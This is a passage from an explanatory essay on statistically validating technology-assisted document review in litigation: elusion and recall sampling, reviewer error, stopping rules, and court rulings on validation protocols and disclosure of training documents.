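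If nobody has read the documents that the software selected, the number of relevant ones among them must also be estimated from a sample. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give an example in which a search of 100,000 sentences selects 30,000 and excludes 70,000. A sample of 300 excluded sentences contains no relevant ones, and a sample of 500 selected sentences contains 100. The simple estimate is that the search found 6,000 relevant sentences and missed none, for a recall of 100 percent. But the samples are also compatible with as many as 853 missed and as few as 4,983 found, so Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari can certify only that recall is at least 85 percent, with 95 percent confidence. If the sample of 300 had contained two relevant sentences, the certified recall would have dropped to about 75 percent.

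*LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025), a set of recommendations for testing language models that screen research papers, advises against intervals based on the binomial distribution because the abstracts in a collection are unlikely to be independent of one another. It suggests repeatedly drawing smaller samples from the validation sample instead. The objection is sound if lawyers sample whole email conversations or want to apply the result to documents that have yet to arrive. It is much weaker for a simple random sample from a fixed collection, because chance affects only which documents are drawn, however similar the documents are. Resampling also cannot supply responsive documents that the original sample did not contain.

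### What a low elusion rate can hide

Lawyers sometimes present a low elusion rate as proof of a good search, but it means little without the prevalence. In a collection of 1 million documents with 1 percent prevalence, 10,000 are responsive. A review that finds 5,000 of them leaves another 5,000 among roughly 990,000 discards. Elusion is then 0.5 percent and recall is 50 percent. A review that found nothing at all would have an elusion rate of only 1 percent. The two measures are connected as follows:

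recall = 1 − (elusion × size of null set) / (prevalence × size of collection)

When responsive documents are rare, the second term can be large even though elusion is tiny.

A keyword search before the TAR stage causes a different problem, because it removes documents before the sample is drawn. If the keywords keep 7,000 of the 10,000 responsive documents and the TAR process finds 80 percent of those, the party has found 5,600, an overall recall of 56 percent. An elusion test on the documents that went into the TAR software would still give a recall of 80 percent, since it would leave out the 3,000 responsive documents that the keywords removed. Grossman and Cormack call such calculations "at best, an extreme case of moving the goalposts". To measure overall recall, the lawyers would have to sample from everything the party collected, including documents with none of the keywords.

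The person who reads the sample also makes mistakes. Among documents with low elusion, wrongly calling a few irrelevant ones responsive can matter more than missing responsive ones. Say that true elusion is 0.5 percent, and that the reviewer recognises 80 percent of responsive documents but wrongly marks 1 percent of the others:

0.80 × 0.5% + 0.01 × 99.5% = 1.4%

In a sample of 2,399, the reviewer would correctly mark about 10 of the 12 responsive documents and wrongly mark about 24 others as responsive. With 80,000 documents produced and 900,000 unread, the estimated recall would be 86 percent when the true figure was 95 percent.

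If the two error rates are known, the lawyers can undo the distortion:

true elusion = (observed elusion − false-mark rate) / (recognition rate − false-mark rate)

With the figures above, this gives 0.5 percent again. But if the reviewer wrongly marked 0.5 percent of the irrelevant documents instead of 1 percent, the answer would be 1.1 percent. Nobody knows a reviewer's error rates that precisely, so it is safer for a senior lawyer to check the labels. Rereading the 34 marked documents takes less than an hour and removes most false alarms. It doesn't find the responsive documents that the reviewer failed to mark, which could be anywhere among the other 2,365. To account for these, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari suggest dividing the upper limit on elusion by the lowest plausible recognition rate. A rate of 80 percent would raise the upper limit in the elusion test above from about 1.5 to 1.9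 percent.

Real error rates can be considerably worse. In the opioid case that Cormack and Grossman analysed in 2026, the contract reviewers rejected 34 percent of the documents that the senior expert considered responsive, and the expert rejected 61 percent of those that the reviewers had accepted. Given the prevalence in that sample, the reviewers marked roughly 8 percent of the nonresponsive documents as responsive. Discarded documents are probably easier to judge than a whole collection, so the rate in an elusion sample should be lower, but 1 percent may be optimistic. Even one expert judging the same documents twice is inconsistent. In earlier work that Cormack and Grossman cite, of the documents that one archivist marked at least once, he marked between 60 and 81 percent both times.

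Errors that favour the producing party are harder to spot. A reviewer who knows that a document comes from the discard pile expects it to be irrelevant. Grossman and Cormack compare such reviewers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from people who knew the answer. If this expectation made the reviewer miss half of the responsive documents in the sample, 1 percent elusion would look like 0.5 percent, and 90 percent recall would look like about 95 percent. Mixing the sample with documents from the production, so that the reviewer can't tell which are which, reduces this bias.

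Finally, an elusion rate counts every responsive document equally, whether it is a meeting invitation or a confession. Lawyers often report that a sample contained no important documents, which is reassuring but weaker than it sounds. If a share q of the unread documents were crucial, the chance of drawing none in a sample of n would be (1 − q)ⁿ. For n = 2,399, this chance is still 5 percent when q is 0.125 percent. The sample is therefore compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with about 1,100 crucial documents among the 900,000. (Statisticians have a shortcut, the "rule of three": if a sample of n contains none of something, the upper limit is about 3/n.)

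Reading more documents strengthens the estimate only slowly. By Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's formula, ruling out ten or more crucial documents among 900,000 would take a sample of about 233,000 with no crucial documents in it. Ruling out even one would take 855,000, or 95 percent of the total. They also prove that no other way of choosing the documents could cut these numbers by more than a constant factor, which is about three in this case. The proof covers audits that must be valid wherever the missed documents are. A lawyer who trusts the software's ranking can search the discarded documents that scored highest and may well find an important email there, but would then be relying on the ranking that the test is meant to check.

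### Estimating recall directly

The more direct approach is to have someone label a random sample of the whole collection, then calculate what share of the sample's responsive documents the review found. Only the responsive documents count toward this estimate of recall. For a margin of 5 points, the formula gives 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05², or about 385 responsive documents. If only 1 percent of the collection is responsive, Yang, Lewis and Frieder point out, a sample would need some 38,500 documents to contain that many, and reading them at 50 an hour would take 770 hours. If recall is close to 80 percent, about 246 responsive documents would be enough, but finding them would still mean reading about 24,600 documents.

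A sample of 2,399 documents from the same collection would contain about 24 responsive ones. If the review had found 80 percent of them, the margin of error for recall would be about 16 percentage points in either direction. Counting the responsive documents already found and sampling only the rest is somewhat more efficient. Suppose reviewers read 20,000 of 1 million documents and find 8,000 of the 10,000 responsive ones. A sample of 2,399 unread documents would typically contain five responsive ones, and recall could be from about 63 to 92 percent. The elusion test described earlier gave a much narrower range because almost 9 percent of that collection was responsive.

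In the opioid case, the range was wide even though prevalence was moderate. The expert labelled a random sample of 1,000 documents and considered 73 of them responsive. The conventional TAR review had found 47 of the 73, which gives an estimated recall of 64 percent, with an interval from 52 to 75 percent. The language-model tool had found 64, or 88 percent, with an interval from 78 to 94 percent.

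Outside the law, too, people assume that a sample's overall margin of error applies to recall. *Accelerating Discovery* (2025) describes a language-model tool for screening research literature. To test it on 8,482 sources, the researchers used the standard sample-size formula with a 5-point margin and drew a sample of 368. The model had marked 11 of these to keep. If about 11 were really relevant and the model had found all but one, its recall in the sample would have been 91 percent, with a confidence interval from about 59 percent to almost 100.

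Grossman and Cormack go further and argue that a precise and accurate estimate of recall for a single lawsuit is not feasible. Researchers devised recall to compare search methods, they argue, and they liken it to the five-year survival rate of a cancer treatment, which helps doctors choose a treatment but which they can't measure for one patient while treating her. A sample of 385 or even 2,400 may reveal a major failure but can't guarantee success. The arithmetic supports them when prevalence is low, but when it is higher and the labels are careful, a party can get an interval narrow enough to be useful. A search method with an excellent record can also fail on a particular collection, and its record would not reveal that.

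Recall figures from different tests are hard to compare. Voorhees's practical ceiling of 65 percent applies when a second person grades the work independently, and Grossman and Cormack estimate that the majority vote of three experts might reach 75 percent. A party can more easily report 90 percent when its own lawyers labelled both the production and the sample.

Stratified sampling can narrow the interval without more reading. The lawyers divide the unread documents into groups, for example by score, type or date, and read a larger share of the groups where they expect to find missed documents. They then weight each group's result by the group's size. In the elusion test, if 7,000 of the 9,000 missed documents are among the 50,000 highest-scoring discards and the other 2,000 are among the remaining 850,000, a simple sample of 2,400 estimates the total to within about 3,600 documents. If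 the lawyers instead read 700 from the high-scoring group and 1,700 from the rest, the margin shrinks to about 2,300. A simple sample would need about 5,600 documents to match that.

If the lawyers are wrong about where the missed documents are, the weighted estimate remains correct on average but becomes less precise. Each responsive document in the sample from the large group represents 500 documents, while each one from the small group represents about 70. Lawyers who forget the weights and divide the number of responsive documents by 2,400 will get a badly wrong answer.

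### Sampling until the result is good enough

All of these formulas assume that the lawyers test the review once. In practice, if a test finds too many missed documents, they often train the software further and test again on a new sample, repeating this until the review passes. Each extra test makes it more likely that the review will pass by luck, even if every sample is new and random.

The bias is easiest to see with a rule called "accept on zero", under which a review passes if the sample contains no responsive documents. A clean sample of 300 supports a claim, with 95 percent confidence, that elusion is below 1 percent. If elusion is actually just over 1 percent, the review has about a 5 percent chance of passing each test. If the extra training between tests doesn't reduce elusion, the chance of passing at least once rises to 22 percent over five tests and 40 percent over ten. After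 such a pass, the lawyers would report 95 percent confidence in a false claim.

Much the same happens when lawyers track an estimate of recall during continuous active learning and stop as soon as it reaches the target. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021) show why with a simple example in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*. Every document in a large collection is relevant, the target is 50 percent recall, and the lawyers have labelled ten random documents in advance. They stop when reviewers reach the fifth of these. On average, recall at that point is 45 percent, because the ten documents divide the reading order into eleven roughly equal stretches and the fifth comes after five of them. Reviewers need to find at most one more of the sample documents to make the estimate right on average, but more than that to be confident that recall has reached the target.

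Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari state the general rule that lawyers must finalize the search before they look at the labels they will use to certify it, and that they need new labels once they have used those to improve the search. Even learning only that a search has failed can influence the next version. Lawyers who expect to test more than once can plan for it by dividing the 5 percent risk of error among the tests. With five tests, each carrying a 1 percent risk, a sample with no relevant documents would need to contain 459 documents instead of 299 to support the claim that elusion is at most 1 percent.

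Lawyers can also compare several cutoff scores if they choose the scores before testing. In one of Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's examples, three cutoffs would send 15, 30 or 38 percent of a collection to reviewers. A sample of 300 documents from below each cutoff contains nothing relevant. After an adjustment for testing three cutoffs at once, the relevant documents missed amount to at most 1.16, 0.95 and 0.84 percent of the collection. If the limit is 1 percent, the lawyers can choose the 30 percent cutoff and avoid reviewing another 8 percent of the collection.

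### Fixing the stopping point in advance

Lewis, Yang and Frieder devised a way to check the results continuously without this bias. It works with any review in which people read documents one after another, whatever the software or the order.

1. Before the review, lawyers label random documents until they have a certain number of responsive ones, r. The reviewers do not know which documents these are.
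2. The lawyers choose a recall target, t, and a confidence level, and calculate how many of the r documents the reviewers must come across before stopping. Call this number j.
3. The reviewers read as usual and stop when they reach the jth of the r documents.

For 95 percent confidence, j is the smallest whole number for which

Σ (from k = 0 to j − 1) of C(r, k) × tᵏ × (1 − t)^(r − k) ≥ 0.95

where C(r, k) is the number of ways to choose k documents out of r. The reasoning is simpler than the formula. Somewhere in the reading order is the point at which the reviewers will have seen 80 percent of all responsive documents. Nobody knows where it is, but each hidden document has about an 80 percent chance of coming before it. With 14 hidden documents, the chance that all 14 come before it is 0.8¹⁴, or 4.4 percent. If the reviewers stop only when they have found all 14, they therefore have less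 than a 5 percent chance of stopping too early. They can check their progress after every document, because the stopping point depends on a number that the lawyers chose beforehand.

With a larger sample, the reviewers can stop before finding all the hidden documents. The table gives the stopping points for 80 percent recall with 95 percent confidence, and about how many random documents the lawyers would have to label if 1 percent of the collection were relevant.

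| Hidden responsive documents | Stop after finding | Share found | Random documents to label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 100% | 1,400 |
| 22 | 21 | 95% | 2,200 |
| 30 | 28 | 93% | 3,000 |
| 50 | 45 | 90% | 5,000 |
| 129 | 111 | 86% | 12,900 |
| 457 | 380 | 83% | 45,700 |

The smallest sample, 14 hidden documents, can prolong a review because reviewers must find all of them and the last may turn up very late. Lewis and colleagues simulated reviews of about 160,000 news stories on nine topics, with 100 random samples of each size. On one hard-to-classify topic, a sample of 14 led in the worst case to 152,324 document readings, almost the whole collection, and a sample of 129 required the least work in the worst case. For a very rare topic that the software recognised easily, 14 required the least work, because each additional hidden document meant labelling about 410 irrelevant ones. Reviewers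 also have to find every document in a sample of 21, so 21 usually took more work than 14, while 22 allows them to miss one and took less.

Lewis and colleagues count recall above the target as a waste of money and sometimes as a harm in itself. They note that a party that would prefer to hand over nothing but must produce 80 percent of the responsive documents is not happier if its contractor delivers 90 percent. The requesting party is unlikely to see the extra documents as a harm. A more accurate stopping rule protects the requesting party against a search that falls short of the target, but it also lets the producing party stop closer to the minimum.

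The guarantee assumes that the labels on the hidden documents are right, and with 14 of them a single mistake can add a lot of reading. If a lawyer wrongly labels an irrelevant lunch invitation as responsive, the software may rank it near the bottom, and the reviewers will have to read almost everything to reach it. The guarantee is also limited because recall here means the share of responsive documents that reviewers have seen, so any that they see and wrongly reject still count as found.

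### Stopping without a guarantee

Labelling thousands of randomly chosen documents is too expensive for many reviews, so lawyers and researchers use cheaper rules. Yang et al. and Lewis et al. describe the main ones.

| Rule | Reviewers stop when | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rounds | they have finished a set number of rounds | ignores what they found |
| "2399" | they have read 2,399 documents plus 1.2 for each responsive one found | ignores the recall target |
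| Few positives | recent batches contain few responsive documents | ignores the recall target |
| Probability cutoff | every unread document scores below a cutoff | ignores the recall target |
| Knee | new finds have become much rarer than early ones | designed for 70% recall |
| Countdown | they have found as many responsive documents as a random sample predicted | may never stop if the prediction is too high |
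| Target | they have found all of ten hidden responsive documents | offers only one recall level |

The target rule, which Cormack and Grossman proposed, is the only one in the table with a valid guarantee. They claimed 70 percent recall with 95 percent confidence. Lewis and colleagues calculated that using ten hidden documents guarantees 74 percent recall at that confidence, and that nine would be enough for 70 percent.

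After a few poor batches, a lawyer can argue that finding another responsive document would take effort out of proportion to its value. If 2 percent of the latest batch is responsive, reviewers will have to read about 50 more documents to find the next one. The knee rule, also from Cormack and Grossman, refines this approach by comparing the early rate of finds with the recent one. If the first 800 documents contained 480 responsive ones and the next 1,200 only 20, the early rate is 60 percent. The rule adds one document to the recent finds as a precaution, so the recent rate is 1.75 percent. The early rate is about 34 times the recent one, and once reviewers have found 150 responsive documents, a ratio of 6 is enough to stop. Neither rule shows whether a different kind of responsive document lies further down the list.

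Yang and colleagues proposed a rule called Quant that uses the software's probabilities to estimate how many responsive documents remain unread. If 900,000 unread documents have an average probability of 1 percent, about 9,000 of them should be responsive. The rule estimates recall by dividing the total probability of the documents already read by the total for the whole collection. A stricter version, QuantCI, also calculates a margin of error and stops the review only when the lower end of the interval reaches the target. In their experiments, both rules came close to a range of recall targets and substantially reduced the amount of reading. But both depend on accurate probabilities. If the model gives low scores to a whole category of responsive documents, the rules will also underestimate how many were missed.

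Other researchers build random sampling into the review itself. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's method first uses a rule of thumb to decide when the review is probably finished, then has reviewers read the remaining documents in random order until a statistical test confirms that they have reached the target. Cormack and Grossman's S-CAL, which they trained on the opioid documents, uses the labels from a weighted random sample both to train the model and to estimate how recall would rise with further reading. Yang and colleagues point out that such methods make active learning less effective, and that lawyers who use commercial software usually cannot change how it selects documents.

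*A Generalised and Adaptable Reinforcement Learning Stopping Method* (Bin-Hezam, 2025) describes a program trained by trial and error to determine when a review should stop. Unlike earlier programs of this kind, which had a fixed recall target, it can work towards several targets and lets the user choose how to balance recall against cost. It performed well against several other methods on six collections, including one from TREC's Legal Track. These results make it a plausible choice for a new lawsuit, but they do not provide the 95 percent guarantee that a random sample of that lawsuit's own documents would.

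Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*, question whether recall should be the target. They worked on medical reviews that combine published studies to measure the accuracy of a diagnostic test. Their two methods stop the review once the studies already read contain enough information to answer the question. This greatly reduced the reading, and in most cases the conclusions were consistent with those from all the evidence. The idea has some appeal in litigation, where, after hundreds of emails about the same meeting, another one rarely changes anything. But the people deciding that enough documents had been found would work for the side that has to hand them over, and they may not share a medical reviewer's interest in getting the right answer.

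## What validation courts require and who may see the results

In January 2018 a federal court in Chicago tried to limit how far a party producing documents could bias the test of its own search. The case concerned an alleged price-fixing conspiracy in the chicken industry, and the order, *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litig* (Gilbert, 2018), set out how every party had to search its files and check the results. Jeffrey Gilbert was the magistrate judge, and Grossman signed the order as special master.

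### The Broiler Chicken protocol

A party runs the validation test once it reasonably believes it has found substantially all the responsive documents. It divides the collection into three groups: documents marked responsive in the review, documents that a person read and rejected, and documents that the software excluded from human review. It then draws random samples of 500 documents from each of the first two groups and 2,000 from the third, and mixes them together. A lawyer who knows the case labels all 3,000 without knowing which group each document came from or how it was labelled before, so that earlier decisions don't influence the new labels.

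To estimate recall, the party scales each result up to the size of its group. For a collection of 1 million documents, the figures might look like this (they are invented):

| Group | Documents | Sample | Responsive, says the expert | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked responsive | 80,000 | 500 | 450 | 72,000 |
| Read and rejected | 20,000 | 500 | 50 | 2,000 |
| Never read | 900,000 | 2,000 | 20 | 9,000 |

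Recall is 72,000 / (72,000 + 2,000 + 9,000), or about 87 percent. An elusion test on the unread documents alone would have given 90 percent, because that calculation treats all 80,000 responsive labels as correct and omits the responsive documents that reviewers wrongly rejected. The order does not require a margin of error, but the sample of unread documents contained only 20 responsive ones, so chance in that sample alone makes any recall between about 82 and 91 percent plausible.

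The other side receives the recall estimate and a table of all 3,000 documents with the expert's labels. It also receives a copy of every non-privileged responsive document in the sample that the producing party had not already produced or set aside for production. These copies may be more useful than the estimate, because Gilbert's order does not treat any recall figure as decisive. It calls 70 to 80 percent "consistent with" an adequate review, but adequacy also depends on what the missed documents contain, so a review somewhat below that range can be adequate and one above it can be inadequate. If a substantial number of the missed documents are neither marginal nor duplicates, the party must keep reviewing and test again. The order does not adjust for the fact that repeated tests improve the odds of passing. If the two sides cannot agree, the special master decides.

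A party that reads every document has to pass the same test. Since it has no unread documents, it samples 2,500 from those its reviewers rejected. Peck had warned against holding TAR to a higher standard than manual review, and this order avoids that by testing both.

The protocol still relies heavily on the producing party. The expert works for that party and may have taken part in the original review. When the expert calls an unproduced document nonresponsive, the other side sees only an identification number and a label. If the expert reads a request too narrowly, the missed documents go undetected and the recall estimate rises. The test also starts after any keyword search, and the order "assumes" that the collection is adequate by then. The order partly makes up for this by letting the requesting party ask to exempt some employees' email from the keyword search and giving it two chances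 to propose changes to the search terms.

### Recall without a pass mark

No court rule fixes how much recall is enough. In *Lawson v. Spirit Aerosystems, Inc* (Mitchell, 2020), Angel Mitchell, a magistrate judge in Kansas, looked instead to other cases and published guidance. Other courts had accepted 75 percent, and the parties in one product-liability case had agreed on 80 percent. She cited the EDRM/Duke guidelines for the view that 75 to 85 percent is appropriate in many cases. She also quoted a warning in a judges' pocket guide that 80 percent may suit one review without being a benchmark for others.

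Larry Lawson, a former chief executive of the aircraft-parts maker Spirit, sued because the company had stopped his retirement pay. Spirit thought his consulting work, which involved another supplier, Arconic, broke his promise not to compete. Lawson wanted documents showing whether the two companies were in the same business. At one stage he gave Spirit 803 search terms to run on ten employees' files. Mitchell told the parties to refine the terms until 85 percent of the hits were responsive, which is a target for precision, and she accepted that they might lose some responsive documents. In samples, 7.8 percent of the hits were responsive, then 5.1 percent with revised terms. The parties gave up on refining the terms and applied continuous active learning to the 322,000 documents the last search had returned.

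Spirit and Lawson had not agreed on a recall target. Spirit planned to stop at 65 percent, and Lawson answered that 75 to 85 percent was more typical. In January 2020 Spirit had reached 68.5 percent. It agreed to continue to 80 percent and finished at 85. It had estimated that reaching 85 percent might cost up to $35,000 more. By then it put the cost of the whole TAR process at about $600,000, or about $66 for each of the 9,128 responsive documents found.

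Lawson then asked for about 800 more documents that Spirit's first-level reviewers had already marked responsive. Spirit's law firm had not yet checked them, and Spirit estimated that checking and producing the remaining documents would cost about $40,000. Mitchell asked whether Lawson would pay, and he refused at once. She denied his request, noting that he could not name a case in which a court had required 100 percent recall.

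On the court's figures, the collection held roughly 10,600 responsive documents, so the extra 800 Lawson wanted would have raised recall to about 93 percent, not 100. But Mitchell had good reasons to doubt that they were worth the money. Lawson already had thousands of documents on the same question, and the answer did not depend on finding a single "smoking gun". More troubling, the ruling lets a party that has reached a recall target withhold documents its own reviewers have marked responsive. Lawson said this would invite gamesmanship, and it could if a party managed to leave its most damaging documents until last.

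In June, Mitchell (2020), in a further order in *Lawson v. Spirit Aerosystems, Inc*, made Lawson pay for the TAR process. She acknowledged that the producing party normally bears its own costs, but made an exception because Lawson had insisted on reviewing a collection that samples had already shown to be mostly irrelevant. Only 3.3 percent of it turned out to be responsive. The district judge, Melgren (2020), upheld the decision in *Lawson v. Spirit Aerosystems, Inc*. According to the law firm Sidley's *Lawson v. Spirit AeroSystems, Inc*, the final bill was about $754,000 for the TAR work plus $94,000 for the cost of claiming the money.

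Lawson's demands were unusually broad, and an investment firm was funding his lawsuit, so the ruling does not mean that anyone who wants higher recall must pay for it. Still, it would make a requesting party with less money hesitate to press for more review.

In *Independent Living Center* (2014), a Los Angeles court ordered the parties to use TAR. According to the Sedona Conference, the city had to produce only the 10,000 documents that the software ranked highest, out of more than two million. This resembles the fixed cutoff of 40,000 that Peck had called a "pig in a poke". The city did not have to run a quality check, and if the plaintiff insisted on one, the plaintiff would pay half. Splitting the cost makes sense if the check is optional, but it is hard to justify if the check is part of the reasonable inquiry that the producing party's lawyer certifies.

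### The documents that keywords remove

Spirit's 85 percent figure covered only the documents that the keywords had returned. The ten employees' files held about 1.2 million documents after duplicates were removed, so the figure left out about three-quarters of them.

The same gap was one reason a TAR plan failed the following year. The plaintiffs had accused makers of two chemicals used in polyurethane of restricting supply to raise prices, and five defendants had collected more than 10 million documents. The court appointed James Francis, a retired judge, as special master for e-discovery. According to *In re Diisocyanates Antitrust Litigation* (Francis, 2021), the defendants planned to narrow the collection with keywords and then use a random sample to estimate how many responsive documents were left. They would read documents in the order the software suggested until they had found 70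 percent of that number, and finish with an elusion test.

In Francis's example, the keywords leave 100,000 documents, of which an estimated 3,000 are responsive, and the reviewers stop when they have found 2,100. They then sample the 30,000 documents they have not read and estimate that these contain another 1,500. Recall is 2,100 / 3,600, or 58 percent, so they have to resume the review. The plan therefore checked recall, but only among the documents the keywords had selected.

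The plaintiffs proposed a test much like the one in *Broiler Chicken*, but with a fourth group for documents that the keywords had excluded. An expert would label 5,000 documents without knowing which group each came from: 500 from those marked responsive and 1,500 from each of the other three groups. At the hearing, the defendants suggested for the first time that they too had meant to count the documents excluded by keywords. Francis noted that this would be a marked change from their written plan, and that they had criticised the plaintiffs' test for counting those documents.

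He found the defendants' plan unreasonable, partly because it tested recall only for the TAR stage, as he restated in *In re Diisocyanates Antitrust Litigation* (2022). Sidley's *In re Diisocyanates Antitrust Litigation* quotes him as saying that the defendants were "ignoring the documents eliminated by search terms". He did not impose the plaintiffs' plan, because the defendants could still choose any reasonable method. The district court adopted his recommendations.

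Francis's legal reasoning may matter more than the result. He held that a reasonable inquiry includes a duty to validate the search, whereas Peck and Buch had based their approval partly on the chance to check the results later. In a simple case, he wrote, a lawyer might trust a properly instructed employee to review a paper file without checking the work later, but a search of hundreds of thousands of documents needs a check, whether it uses TAR or keywords.

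Francis quotes an earlier Illinois order about keywords, *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al* (2018), which calls validation and quality assurance "fundamental principles to ESI production" (ESI is electronically stored information). The judge in that case opens with Donald Rumsfeld's remark about "known unknowns" and says litigants might not use a way of knowing them even if they had one, since the answer is sometimes bad and lawyers would then rather not know. The order applies null-set sampling to documents that keywords fail to retrieve.

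In October 2022, Francis recommended that three defendants in the chemical makers' dispute restart reviews they had regarded as finished, according to eDiscovery Today's *Special Master Recommends that Defendants Ordered to Resume TAR Process* (2022). They would normally continue until the last two batches contained no more than 10 percent responsive documents, with some allowance for how significant those documents were. This was close to the stopping rule the plaintiffs had proposed the year before.

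Courts disagree more openly about whether a party may run keywords before TAR, though the Sedona Conference says a growing number of decisions allow it. In the *Biomet* litigation over hip implants (2013), the company used keywords to cut 19.5 million documents and attachments to 3.9 million, then applied TAR. The plaintiffs wanted it to start again and apply TAR to the full set. The judge said he had to decide only whether Biomet's method met its obligations, not which method was better, and he would not make the company spend "a million, or millions" to test the plaintiffs' theory.

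That is a fair answer to the request they made, but it does not make the loss small. The keywords had removed 15.6 million documents, and if 1 percent of those were responsive, Biomet would have missed 156,000. Reviewers can estimate such a loss by reading a random sample for a few days, but recovering the documents means repeating much of the project.

In *Livingston v. City of Chicago* (2020), the judge allowed the city to run agreed search terms first and then use TAR to decide which of the results were responsive. The judge thought that applying the software to the whole collection would be burdensome and wasteful. The city also helped its case by disclosing its software and its plan for validating the results. In *Rio Tinto*, Peck had let the parties run keywords before TAR because they had agreed to, though he remarked that keywords should not come first in a perfect world.

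Other courts have opposed narrowing a collection with keywords before applying TAR. In *FCA v. Cummins* (2017), a federal court in Michigan said that applying TAR first is the preferred method. In the *Allergan* litigation over breast implants (2022), the defendants claimed a general principle that parties may use TAR after search terms, but the special masters found no such accepted principle, according to Sidley's *In re Allergan Biocell Textured Breast Implant Products Liability Litigation*. The plaintiffs had argued that running TAR first would be more accurate and no more burdensome. They also complained that the defendants had supplied no data on how much time or money their approach would save, as eDiscovery Today's *Request to Use TAR Denied by Special Master* (2022) reports.

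Much of the disagreement comes from the different circumstances in which the question arises. Biomet had already done the work, and the parties in Chicago's case had already agreed on search terms. If the work has not started and the cost is bearable, the better practice is to run TAR on the whole collection. Otherwise, sampling the documents that the keywords exclude would at least allow the recall estimate to account for the relevant ones the keywords missed.

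### From shared training sets to "discovery on discovery"

Early users of TAR often showed their opponents the documents they had trained it on. MSL promised to do so in *Da Silva Moore*. In a 2012 case brought by the federal housing regulator against JPMorgan, the producing party also agreed to show its training set to the other side. The judge said the process "needs transparency and cooperation of counsel".

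When a party refused to disclose its seed set, the documents used to train the software, judges doubted that they could force it to do so. The plaintiffs in *Biomet* asked for the entire set, including the irrelevant documents that the judge said had taught the software "what not to find". He saw no authority to order this, because the rules entitle a party only to relevant material, but he urged Biomet to reconsider. A Nebraska court reached the same result in 2015, commenting that the language of the rules, if not their spirit, supported the refusal.

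Continuous active learning also made the first training documents less informative, because every later review decision trains the software too. In *Rio Tinto*, Peck had suggested that requesting parties check the results instead of those documents.

By about 2018 judges were calling requests to examine how an opponent had searched "discovery on discovery," and they generally refused them unless the requesting party could point to something wrong with the production. Yardi, the defendant in *Entrata*, wanted its opponent's complete TAR method and results to judge whether the production was adequate. The court held that Rule 26(g) does not require lawyers to disclose how they collected and reviewed documents. Yardi had not identified any deficiency, and it had waited until the last day of fact discovery to file its motion.

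In *Kaye v. New York City Health and Hospitals* (2020), the defendants had already named their software and described their workflow and validation. The plaintiff also wanted the search terms the defendants had used before TAR. The judge refused to order their disclosure, writing that a receiving party has no right "in the first instance" to examine how the other side made its production.

The rule that suspicion is not enough remains in force. Conventus Law traces it to *Taylor v. Google* (2024), from the federal court for northern California. New York Law Journal's *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (2026) describes a later case in which the same district court refused to order metrics for a language model's review because the plaintiffs had shown no "specific deficiency".

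Some parties do find evidence that documents may be missing. The Sedona Conference reports a 2022 ruling about a company that was not a party to the chicken litigation. The plaintiffs had negotiated search terms with the company and later found that it had also used TAR. They had reason to think documents might be missing because the defendants had produced many more emails involving the company than the company had. The court did not order the company to produce every document that matched the terms, but it did order it to explain how it had narrowed the collection and why it had left documents out. In a tobacco case, a problem with predictive coding had kept relevant documents from being produced, and the court allowed the plaintiffs a three-hour deposition about the search, mainly because the defendants had earlier agreed to one.

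Courts have also let the other side see more of the process when a party breaks its own agreement. In the *Valsartan* litigation over blood-pressure drugs (2020), a defendant waited more than a year to reveal that it might use TAR, although a court order required timely notice. It then rejected a negotiated protocol because it did not want the plaintiffs to see 5,000 of the documents that the software had excluded. It told the court it was abandoning TAR but used it anyway. The court imposed the protocol, and the plaintiffs got to choose the 5,000 documents themselves.

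### The Uber order

In July 2026 a judge ordered disclosure on weaker evidence than this in the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) lawsuit against Uber in northern California. eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court* (2026) reports that Uber had produced about 18,000 documents from employees' files and described this part of its production as 25 percent complete. The FTC calculated that the total would be about 72,000, which it called "shockingly low". Uber answered that the 25 percent figure excluded messages from Slack, the workplace chat program, and that the total would be closer to 156,000.

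The FTC asked for a recall target of 85 percent instead of 75, and for a random sample of the training documents that Uber's reviewers had marked nonresponsive. Judge Thomas Hixson refused to change the target because the production deadline was only 11 days away. He did not hold that 75 percent was enough, so the ruling gives other parties no threshold to rely on.

Uber's reviewers were marking about 10 percent of the documents responsive. Uber thought the rate was low because the search terms were broad, while the FTC suspected that the reviewers were reading its requests too narrowly. "There is no real way to answer that question without data," Hixson wrote. He granted the request for a sample, ordering Uber to hand over 300 randomly chosen, non-privileged documents from those its reviewers had rejected in the first seed set.

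Uber had objected that the training documents were work product, meaning material that reveals a lawyer's thinking about a case. Both sides cited *Winfield v. City of New York* (2017), in which the court treated the city's description of its TAR process as work product. The court still ordered a sample of 300 documents, after finding that reviewers had wrongly labelled five of 20 documents the city submitted. Hixson added that if a nonresponsive label revealed too much of a lawyer's thinking, a responsive label would too, and no party could produce documents.

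Uber preferred to draw the sample from the software's output. Hixson chose the seed set partly because Uber could deliver it before the deadline and partly because the 10 percent rate had stayed fairly constant, which suggested that the reviewers had been consistent from the start.

A sample of 300 rejected documents was large enough for the question he was asking. If reviewers accept 10 percent of documents, they reject nine for each one they accept. If 5 percent of the rejected documents were responsive, the reviewers would be missing almost one responsive document for every two they accepted, and the sample would contain about 15 of the missed documents. At 50 documents an hour, Uber's lawyers could check all 300 for privilege in six hours.

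The sample was also a better remedy than the higher recall target. If Uber's reading of the requests was too narrow, raising recall from 75 to 85 percent would only have brought in more documents of the kind Uber already considered responsive.

The order is hard to reconcile with the stricter statements of the "specific deficiency" rule, and it does not bind other judges because it is a trial-level ruling. *When the AI Is the Reviewer*, an analysis by the law firm Paul Hastings, cites it as a sign that courts may still require metrics or samples. Uber had itself benefited from similar scrutiny a year earlier. In litigation over sexual assaults on passengers, the same federal court let Uber audit how the plaintiffs' lawyers had judged their clients' social media posts, according to JD Supra's *2026 eDiscovery Guidance from 2025 Cases*.

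### Secrecy and scrutiny

Producing parties have legitimate reasons to withhold their training documents. The nonresponsive emails among them can contain salaries, medical details and plans for unrelated deals, and an opponent who reads them may find material for a new claim. A seed set that lawyers picked by hand may reveal which issues worry them, though a random sample reveals much less of this. Disclosure can also add legal costs, because the other side can dispute every label it sees.

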